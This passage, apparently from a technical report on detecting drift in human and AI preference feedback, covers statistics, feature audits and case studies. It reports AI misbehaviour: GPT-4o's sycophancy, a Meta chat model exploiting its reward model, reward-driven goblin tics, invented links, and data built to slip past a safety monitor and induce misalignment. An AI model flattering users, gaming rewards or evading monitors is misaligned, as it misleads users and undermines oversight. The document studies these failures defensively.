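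Some of the reported turnover is noise between runs. When Mistral's new version replaced the old one, 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% changed, but that was only 14 points more than the average change between two runs of the same version. A developer should therefore run the old judge again on the anchors before attributing every difference to the new one.

Anchors may also differ from the rest of the data. Gemma's average shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.11 on a wider pool. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the shift was smaller on the anchors (0.45) than on the wider pool (0.73). Anchors drawn at random from real batches should be more representative, at least at first. As prompts change, a developer can replace a quarter of the anchors each round, judging both the outgoing and incoming items in that round so that results can be linked across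 rounds.

### What educational testing adds

Human anchor sets are rare in AI. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that in widely used preference datasets, the same person seldom rates the same output twice. Exam boards have long used something similar to anchor sets. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), for example, gives current scorers answers that earlier scorers marked, to check whether standards have changed.

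The exam boards' limits don't transfer well to preference data. NCES, the US agency for education statistics, expects agreement between new and earlier scores to stay within 8 percent of the agreement among the earlier scorers on items with two or three score levels. It also expects a Cohen's kappa above 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People are much less consistent about which answer they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each answer won half the time, kappa would be about 0.36.

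Agreement between annotators can also stay the same when their opinions shift together. Two independent annotators who each choose the cautious answer 45% of the time agree on 50.5% of pairs, and they agree just as often if both move to 55%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that agreement checks would therefore miss a shift caused by shared working conditions.

Agreement may also change as annotators gain experience. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled the same texts before and after a larger annotation project on social influence. Agreement among experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while agreement among non-experts barely changed. A rise like this could mean that annotators are applying the guidelines better or picking up each other's habits.

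Choosing anchor pairs by their earlier verdicts can make preferences appear to shift when they haven't. Suppose annotators choose the cautious answer 80% of the time on every pair. To get a balanced set, a developer selects 50 pairs on which the earlier annotator chose the cautious answer and 50 on which they chose the other. New annotators with the same standards would choose the cautious answer on about 80% of these 100 pairs, up from 50%.

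Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found in simulations that the usual comparison of old and new scores fails for this reason. Their solution requires two first-round verdicts on each item. The developer uses one to select the items and compares the other with the new verdict. In the example, the two compared verdicts would each favour caution 80% of the time. Selecting anchors at random, regardless of their verdicts, also avoids the problem.

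Exam researchers also separate a scorer's general strictness from strictness on particular questions. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this approach, called Rasch measurement, to human and AI raters. The model adds a term for each rater on each question, which is zero if the rater is as strict on that question as on the others. Every AI rater was more lenient than expected when asked whether a text was hate speech. For preference data, similar terms could show, for example, that verdicts had changed by 15 points on abortion but hardly at all on other topics.

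### How many judgements are enough?

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real change of a given size. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ needs about this many independent judgements per round:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a change of five points near 50% takes about 1,600 items per round. Judging the same items in both rounds reduces this number because item difficulty no longer adds noise. Only items whose verdict changes carry information about the shift. If a share $f$ of verdicts changes in either direction and the overall rate moves by $d$, the number of items needed is about $(1.96 + 0.84)^2 f/d^2$.

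| Change near 50% | Different items, per round | Same items, 32% of verdicts change | Same items, 10% of verdicts change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 250 | 78 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 1,000 | 310 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 6,300 | 2,000 |

The 32% column uses the 68% self-agreement from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which is a rough guide because it comes from only ten people. In a set of 1,000 items, 320 verdicts would change, and a five-point shift would mean 185 changed in one direction and 135 in the other. McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance is larger than chance would explain. If different people judge the items in each round, more verdicts will change and the saving will be smaller, disappearing when 50% of verdicts change.

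An AI judge with stable settings usually changes fewer verdicts between runs, so it needs fewer anchors.

It is easy to miss a shift when few items are repeated. Two annotators for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical style in research papers, unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One annotator marked 5.6% of recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Among the repeated items, only two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed back, so McNemar's test was not significant (p = 0.5). Reaching significance would have taken at least six changes, all in the same direction.

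All these numbers are correct only if the judgements are independent. If each annotator supplies 20 judgements, and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs nearly twice as many, or about 3,100 per round instead of 1,600. Spreading the anchors across more people takes fewer judgements than having a few people judge more of them.

### False alarms and slow changes

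In a large batch, a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. Chance would produce a difference that large only 0.15% of the time, but few people would act on it.

The remedy is to set a minimum effect size as well as a significance level. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose dividing the change in each share by $\sqrt{q_j(1-q_j)}$ and averaging the results, weighted by the old shares. They treat averages above 0.1 as important. The bank's change scores 0.01. The earlier change in prompts scores 0.23, which is important by this measure but small by the PSI. A better threshold for feedback data would depend on the stakes, and would be lower for contested pairs than for cover letters.

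Running many tests also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of raising at least one. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For 200 tests, that raises the number of judgements needed to detect a five-point change from 1,600 to about 4,000 per round. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false. When Zhang and Yang applied it to 11 results, Gemma's shift towards strictness (p ≈ 0.045) was no longer significant.

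Checking the same stream repeatedly causes a similar problem. Li evaluated the common practice of running a 5%-level test after every new anchor score. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money, and each new score raises or lowers the total. If nothing has changed, the total does not grow on average, so the chance of it ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. A developer can therefore check the total as often as it likes. In Li's comparison, this method raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams and detected the more lenient judge in 97% of runs.

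Comparing each round only with the previous one can miss slow changes. Suppose the share of verdicts favouring agreeable answers rises by one point per round, and each round has 1,600 independent judgements. Each comparison with the previous round has about a 9% chance of detecting the rise. Comparing the fifth new round with a fixed reference round raises the chance to about 80%, because the difference has grown to five points. Errors in the reference round affect every later comparison, so that round should be larger than the others. A developer that deliberately changes its policy can start a new reference round, but should also keep the old one so that a series of small approved changes stays visible.

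A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations that point in the same direction. For increases, with $x_t$ the rate in round $t$, $x_0$ the reference rate and $k$ an allowance for noise,

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - x_0 - k)$$

If the rate is 1, 2, 3 and 4 points above the reference in four successive rounds, subtracting an allowance of one point each round gives running totals of 0, 1, 3 and 6, so an alarm set at five goes off in the fourth round. A second chart tracks decreases. These charts need time to accumulate evidence, so they work better with weekly batches than with a handful of training rounds.

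These detectors can also miss small shifts. Li tested one of them, Page-Hinkley, after setting its threshold to limit false alarms. It detected the more lenient judge in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% of runs on a second dataset, which consists of summaries.

### Weighting a batch back to a target mix

If the mix of sources or topics has changed, the developer can restore the earlier mix by giving each record a weight equal to its category's target share divided by its current share. To return the prompts in the example from 35/30/35 to 50/30/20, the developer would give technical prompts a weight of 1.43, writing prompts 1 and advice prompts 0.57.

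Unequal weights make the batch less informative, because the results depend more heavily on fewer records. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give an average of the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 10,000 prompts, it falls to about 8,900 in this example, a modest drop. The drop is much larger if a group has nearly disappeared.

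| Group's current share | Weight per record for a 30% target | Effective size of 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 9,400 |
| 5% | 6 | 4,300 |
| 1% | 30 | 1,100 |
| 0% | impossible | – |

If the group's share is 5%, its 500 records count as 3,000, so one careless annotator in that group could noticeably affect the next model. Capping those weights at 3 would raise the effective size from 4,300 to about 7,500, but the group would then supply only 18% of the total weight instead of 30%. Collecting more data from that group is better if there is time.

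### How well shift detectors perform

*Failing Loudly* is one of the broadest comparisons of these methods. Rabanser and colleagues altered two image datasets in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. They varied how strong each change was and how many images it affected, then recorded how often each method detected it at the 5% significance level.

| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
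|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Chi-square test on predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |

Small changes were much harder to find. When a change affected only 10% of images, the best method detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% with 1,000.

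Removing examples of one class is the closest equivalent to a composition shift. The best method detected this in 7% of tests with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000, averaged over removing a tenth, half or all of the class. The method had to infer the classes from the images, whereas a developer that has recorded each item's source can directly compare each source's share of the batches. That should work much better for all but the smallest changes.

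These tests used only images and did not include changes in labels. More recent work covers text but not preferences. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) counts how often an old item's closest match in the combined data is also old. The method performed about as well as MMD and similar tests when applied to artificial text and to false statements by models.

Li's experiments come closest to feedback monitoring, since they use real answers and human ratings. But Li monitored a single AI judge that scored one answer at a time, rather than a changing pool of people choosing between two answers.

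Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, use preference pairs from six public datasets, but study how well reward models transfer rather than how to detect a shift. Even with the original labels, a reward model trained on one dataset and tested on another in the same broad category scored on average 5.2 points lower than a model trained on the second. The datasets differed in their prompts, answers and labelling methods all at once, and some differences were very large. Prompts averaged 565 tokens in one dataset and 162 in another. Such datasets would be much easier to tell apart than two batches from the same developer with only a small change between them.

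None of these published benchmarks measures how often a detector would catch a realistic change between successive batches of human preferences. A developer can estimate this with its own records. It could first split an old batch at random many times and count how often its tests raise a false alarm. It could then replace 10% of one vendor's records with another's, or reverse 5% of the verdicts on one topic, and count how often the tests detect the change.

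## Testing what a new batch would teach the model

The size of a statistical difference between two batches may not reflect how much it matters for training. Suppose a new vendor's annotators write their prompts in British spelling. A classifier would tell the new prompts from the old ones almost perfectly, but the spelling gives a judge no reason to prefer either answer. Now suppose requests for dieting advice grow from 1% to 6% of prompts, and annotators nearly always choose the answer that recommends eating very little. The population stability index would be 0.09, below the usual threshold of 0.1, yet the next model could learn to give dangerous advice.

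Reward models and DPO learn from the difference between the two answers' scores, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. A trait that appears in only 5% of pairs can still have a strong effect if it is nearly always in the chosen answer and not the rejected one, because the other 95% of pairs provide no evidence against it. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answers, so the model can pick up any trait of the examples, including spelling.

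### Features that separate chosen from rejected answers

The simplest audit counts patterns that the developer already suspects. Nie and colleagues compare how often emojis, stock phrases and kinds of formatting appear in chosen and rejected answers, and update the list of patterns as their model changes. This takes little effort, but it misses any pattern that nobody thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder can find patterns that nobody listed in advance. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct a long list of numbers, such as a text's embedding, from a few active "features". Because only a few can be active at once, many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a joke or a refusal.

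Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used this method on seven preference datasets. They subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's and trained an autoencoder on the differences, with 32 features per dataset and about four active for each pair. A language model read five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and wrote a short description of it. Another model then applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded descriptions that did not match the feature's activity. Finally, they estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of winning:

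$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

$z_j$ measures how much more strongly answer A shows feature $j$ than answer B does, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. A positive $\beta_j$ means answers with the feature tend to win when length is held constant.

The autoencoder and its descriptions don't require preference labels. They show the dataset's "measurable preferences", the ways in which paired answers differ. The last step shows the "expressed preferences", the differences that correlate with an answer being preferred. Either can change between rounds.

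PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction but measured different preferences. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and they differed more in content.

Preferences sometimes conflicted between datasets. On Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In the HH-RLHF dataset, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the Arena data and found that it picked the right answer on only 8.9% of safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature raised its accuracy to 46.2%, with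 no clear loss on other skills.

The features in these audits captured only about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting verdicts. A feature's name can also mislead. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues concluded from the pairs that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A model might still learn to avoid the subject even where it is relevant.

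### An audit of the Dolci dataset

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) went further by training a model to check an audit's predictions. The team used Dolci, an open post-training dataset, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had already fine-tuned on Dolci's example answers. They applied an autoencoder to the model's internal activity and grouped related features into clusters.

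They searched the preference pairs in two ways. One search started from a kind of answer, such as a refusal, and looked for the parts of the dataset where the labels favoured or opposed it. The other started from a kind of prompt, such as physics questions, and looked for what distinguished the chosen answers there. Both compared one part of the dataset with the rest:

$$\Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside}}$$

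Here $\bar{u}$ is the average amount by which a feature is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Suppose that among dangerous requests, 10% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones are refusals, so $\bar{u}$ is −0.30. If $\bar{u}$ is −0.05 among all other requests, $\Delta$ is −0.25. Subtracting the average for other requests removes biases found across the whole dataset, such as a preference for longer answers. It would also hide a preference that had grown equally everywhere since the last round, so a developer should record $\bar{u}$ as well.

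Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. Predictions from the answer-based search explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9), and those from the prompt-based search explained 58%. Many prompt clusters made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. The test prompts came from Dolci, so these figures may overstate how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

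The audit found that some of Dolci's labels favoured complying with unsafe requests. After DPO, the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard tests, as did three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The models also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, so a developer who tracked only wrongful refusals would have seen an improvement.

The prompt-based search turned up narrower problems. After DPO, the model was more likely to flatter people who asked about speculative physics, and it added more web links to answers on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented. Its scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the physics problem. An audit can therefore help a developer decide which tests to write.

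In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues deliberately added unwanted traits, including overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote the example answers for 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to show the trait. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they created new pairs in which only the chosen answer showed it. The model learned each of the five traits they tried, and they report that goblins appeared in 50% of answers to a standard set of test questions. Because they altered both stages, the experiment does not show what altering 5% of the preference data alone would do.

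Finding the responsible examples does not always solve the problem. The researchers filtered out preference pairs that encouraged questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a much larger group of such examples in the fine-tuning data, which a developer who audited only the preference pairs would have missed.

### Comparing audits between rounds

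Two autoencoders trained on different batches learn different features, so a developer can't directly compare the two feature lists. Movva and colleagues faced the same problem when comparing datasets, so they wrote one list of features and had a language model decide, for 10,000 pairs from each dataset, which answer showed each feature more. They then estimated each feature's effect on winning as before. Flippant jokes, for example, helped an answer win on Reddit and Arena but counted against it in HH-RLHF.

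A developer could do the same with rounds of feedback. The figures below are invented.

| Feature | Pairs that differ on it | Effect on win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses bulleted lists | 40% → 22% | +15 → +15 |
| Refuses the request | 6% → 1% | +12 → +12 |
| Endorses the user's plan | 10% → 11% | −3 → +8 |

The change in lists is the largest by share but probably the least important. Annotators still favour refusals, but few pairs now contain one, so a model trained only on the new batch would learn less about when to refuse. The last row is the most worrying, because annotators used to mark down answers that endorsed the user's plan and now prefer them. A test of topics or text might not detect this change.

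The developer must score both batches with the same language model, which means rescoring the old batch if the model changes. Training a new autoencoder on each batch still helps find features missing from the list, and the developer can then score both batches for those features.

Existing lists offer a starting point. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 Arena verdicts, then merged them into 21 categories, such as clarity, accuracy and humour, that covered over 89% of the reasons. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, had a language model propose yes-or-no statements about texts and kept those that best helped another model to predict the texts. Both methods normally discard rare patterns. Vodrahalli and colleagues set the cut-off at 1% of the data and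 Bravansky and colleagues at an adjustable 5%, but some of the prompt clusters in Dolci were far smaller than either.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a related method that extracts features from a reward model and sorts them by whether they are associated with preferred or rejected answers. This could help a developer check what a reward model has learned before using it in reinforcement learning.

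### Scoring a new batch with an old reward model

A developer can also have last round's reward model predict the new verdicts. If its accuracy falls from 72% on old data to 57% on the new batch, something has changed. Nie and colleagues report such a comparison for Meta's character models, using four batches of data from late 2024. Each reward model in the table below was trained on all the data up to the month shown, and the percentages are its accuracy on each batch.

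| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

These figures are for annotators who judged the latest reply in an existing conversation. When annotators themselves chatted with the characters, the September model scored 60.8% on its own batch and 50% to 51% on later ones, which is about chance.

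The September model's fall to 57% could mean that the October pairs were unlike its training data, or that they were harder to judge. Both can happen at once, because when the model that writes the answers improves, its answers become less familiar and closer in quality. The annotators' standards could also have changed.

Noisy labels alone could produce a fall this large. If a reward model identifies the better answer with probability $a$, and each label is correct with probability $q$, independently of the model's mistakes, its measured accuracy is

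$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

With $a$ at 90%, measured accuracy is 74% if 80% of the labels are correct and 58% if 60% are. Nie and colleagues saw that label noise can hide much of a reward model's improvement. When they scored a model against one annotator's labels, training raised its accuracy from 59.0% to only 60.2%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, training raised the same model's accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%.

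The other rows of the table help distinguish between these explanations. If only 60% of the October labels had been correct, even a perfect reward model would have scored 60% on them. The October model scored 72.1%, so the new batch was probably unfamiliar rather than much harder or noisier. This assumes the test pairs were kept separate from the training pairs. If pairs from the same conversation ended up in both, the scores on each model's own batches would be too high.

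The December model did slightly better on the September batch than the September model had. If annotators had reversed their standards, learning the new standards should have made the December model worse at predicting the old verdicts. Nie and colleagues credit the compatibility between the batches to consistent annotation guidelines. The result does not completely rule out a change in judgement, because a large reward model might learn to recognise which period an answer came from and apply different standards to each.

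To test what a new batch would teach the model, a developer needs to train a second reward model on data that includes part of the batch, then check both the old and new models on held-out pairs from both batches. Overall accuracy can barely change even when annotators reverse their verdicts on an important topic. Suppose 2% of pairs concern self-harm and the annotators reverse their verdicts on all of them. A reward model that was right 72% of the time on every topic before the reversal would be right 71.1% of the time overall after it. Reporting accuracy by topic and source would reveal the change, as would reading the pairs on which the old model was most confident and wrong.

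### Version 12 of Meta's character model

Reward models can also compare a new chat model with the previous one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model prefers the new model's answer. Developers normally want it to exceed 50%, but a very high win rate can mean that the chat model has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

This seems to have happened with version 12 of Meta's character model. Its win rate was 70.7% on user traffic, compared with the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from testers and data vendors. When Meta tested the model with randomly chosen users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth rose by just 0.05%. The share of answers with emojis had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had fitted the model too closely to the user traffic behind the reward model.

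Averaging the two win rates would have given 57%, which looks healthy, and would have hidden the warning. Keeping the two sources separate revealed it without a test on users.

Meta afterwards set a limit of 65% for these win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between the two sources as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. However, one failed version is weak evidence for an exact limit. Meta also decided to stop optimising directly for predicted user reactions, such as a thumbs-up, and changed its guidelines and data to reduce emojis, so the limit may not fully explain the rise. A developer concerned with values would need its own limit, since a model can become more engaging and more flattering at the same time.

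### Trial runs with one source left out

The most direct way to learn what a batch would teach a model is to train one on it. A developer can train a small model on the full batch, then train further copies that each leave out one source, such as a vendor or a judge model. Every copy then answers the same value questions, scored for stance as in the experiments on opinion mixtures. The effect of source $k$ is

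$$E_k = v(\text{all sources}) - v(\text{all except } k)$$

where $v$ is the result on one topic. If the model supports assisted dying in 62% of its answers after training on everything and 54% without vendor B, that vendor's data added eight points.

Removing a source also shrinks the dataset, which can change the model by itself. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of filtering 1,000 ordinary conversations before fine-tuning. On three of four models, discarding a random half of the data led to more misaligned answers than keeping all of it or filtering it. A fair test of vendor B's data would therefore compare the run without it to a run that leaves out the same number of randomly chosen records.

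Liu and colleagues found that results also vary between runs on identical data. If the standard deviation between runs is three points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.2 points, and an eight-point effect would fall just short of significance at the 5% level. Five runs of each kind would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points. Testing ten sources this way would take 55 training runs, not counting the runs with random records removed. Testing only the sources that supply many contested pairs would take far fewer runs.

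Leaving out one source at a time can miss a lesson that two sources share. If data from vendors A and B both favour flattery, the model may become just as flattering with either one left out, so neither would appear to have an effect. Leaving out both together would reveal the problem, as would adding each source separately to the previous round's data. Adding sources separately is also closer to the decision a developer faces when a batch arrives.

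The questions should include topics that the batch covers and topics it doesn't, because learned preferences spread only partly to new questions. They should also include prompts based on the feature audit, since a standard list of political questions would not have revealed the flattery about physics.

### Do small models predict large ones?

A trial on a small model is useful only if the large model would change in a similar way. *Alignment Forecasting* examined a closely related question. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. They then used the five strongest models to test how well various methods could forecast, before training, whether a dataset would make a model noticeably worse.

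In their best method, an AI agent read a sample of the data, and other AI ratings estimated how strongly and broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour. A simple regression combined these ratings with how often each failure usually occurs and how often the model already showed it before this training. Given one case in which the failure appeared and one in which it did not, the method ranked them correctly 80% of the time. Although it did not use results from training weaker models on the same dataset, it beat both language models that had seen those results and a majority vote of the weaker models' results.

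This is a reason to be cautious about small trials, but it doesn't show that they are useless. The language models may have made poor use of the results, and a majority vote ignores how large each effect was. Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model did, which gives some reason to think that results from one model will carry over to another. Similarly, the loss of safeguards after training on Dolci appeared in both the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models.

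However, Bhatia and colleagues found that the same preference training changed one small model's values much more than another's, depending on how each had been fine-tuned earlier. None of these studies covers the largest current models. A developer could run the trial on its own models at two or three sizes and look for effects that persist or grow as size increases. It could also compare the trial's prediction with the result of each full training run, which over several rounds would show how far to trust its trials.

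### What screening can miss

Asking a language model directly what a batch would teach works poorly. The leading models that Chen and colleagues tested ranked a pair of cases correctly only 48% to 65% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Reading a batch does take fewer resources than training on it, and many developers already use AI to screen data for harmful content.

Even their best method would raise many false alarms. It was right about 70% of the time on a test set split evenly between the two outcomes. If it is equally accurate on both outcomes, and 22% of cases are harmful, as in the original test data, about 40% of its alarms would be correct. If only one batch in 50 were harmful, fewer than 5% would be correct. The method might still help choose which batches to test by training.

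The evidence for the forecasts also comes from multiple-choice answers after supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Using the method to help filter ordinary conversations reduced misaligned choices in four models, but the benefit was unclear when Chen and colleagues tested one of those models in open conversation. They did not test preference data.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data which passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production could still make a small research model misaligned. They were deliberately trying to defeat the monitor, so the result does not show how often this happens in ordinary batches. But it does mean that developers still need to test the trained model after the data has passed every check.

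## Two failures at OpenAI and what could have caught them

OpenAI has published accounts of two training changes whose effects it noticed only after release. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people and endorse bad ideas. From November 2025, successive GPT-5 models mentioned goblins more and more often. In both cases OpenAI blames a reward signal. A reward signal is a weighted source of feedback, so the checks for vendors and judge models also apply to it.

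### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, and added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not report how it weighted the reward signals.

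Adjustments that pass separate tests can fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 points below a frank one, and two new signals, A and B, each score it 1 point above. Reinforcement learning favours the answer with the higher combined score.

| Weights | Flattering answer's lead over the frank one |
|---|---|
| Primary signal only | −0.40 |
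| 80% primary, 20% A | −0.12 |
| 80% primary, 20% B | −0.12 |
| 60% primary, 20% A, 20% B | +0.16 |

The frank answer gets the highest combined score when either new signal is added alone, but not when both are added, even though the primary signal's scores don't change.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against good results from the evaluations and the user trial. It released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

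*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a somewhat different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the release to discuss the model's sycophancy. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if staff had noticed the problem but discussed it outside the formal tests.

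The rollback didn't remove the problem either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but that version was among "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. A team comparing the April model only with the March one would therefore have underestimated how far the model had drifted.

How OpenAI turned the clicks into a reward is less clear. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that this model was too easy to exploit. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users who click thumbs-up are always judging answers to their own prompts, whereas paid annotators often judge answers to someone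 else's.

It is also unclear whether thumbs data were a new source. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected them for years, seemed to be using them this way for the first time. Yet OpenAI's shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs feedback as a normal part of teaching its models. Perhaps OpenAI had previously used the data for something else, such as choosing examples. A record that listed only "user ratings" as a source would not show such a change.

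### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of mentioning goblins to GPT-5.1. Users had complained in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

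The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its number of mentions per response was about 78 times that of all other responses.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same task that did and didn't contain "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how large the difference was. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for the creature answers in 16. If there were only 21 and they were independent, a reward equally likely to favour either kind of answer would favour the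 creature answers in at least 16 about once in 75 audits.

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. OpenAI also found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were mentioned suspiciously often too, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

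OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, OpenAI published its explanation after *Wired* reported on this instruction.

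### When a model's answers train the next model

OpenAI describes a loop that starts when a reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contain a tic. The model produces the tic more often, and developers use its answers as fine-tuning examples for the next model. Those examples carry the tic into the next round even if the original reward no longer applies.

Whether such a loop grows or dies out depends on two quantities. Let $m$ be the share of fine-tuning examples that the previous model wrote, and let selection make answers with the habit $\lambda$ times as common among the chosen examples as among the model's answers overall. If people's examples show the habit at a low rate $h$, and fine-tuning reproduces the mix in its data, the habit's rate $g$ in the next round is approximately

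$$g_{t+1} = m\lambda\, g_t + (1-m)\,h$$

Suppose 80% of the examples come from the previous model, and the habit starts at the human rate of 1 in 10,000 answers. If selection favours it by a factor of 1.5, then $m\lambda$ is 1.2 and its rate keeps growing, reaching about 4 in 10,000 after five rounds. If the factor is 1.2, then $m\lambda$ is 0.96 and the rate levels off at five times the human rate.

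Removing the reward sets $\lambda$ to 1, but the habit fades slowly. In the first example, it would still appear in about 2.5 of every 10,000 answers three rounds later. Filtering the examples as well, as OpenAI did, should work faster. This simplified arithmetic leaves out the direct effect of reinforcement learning, but it shows why the share of model-written examples matters. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, points out that OpenAI doesn't disclose this share or how often the models mentioned goblins in absolute terms.

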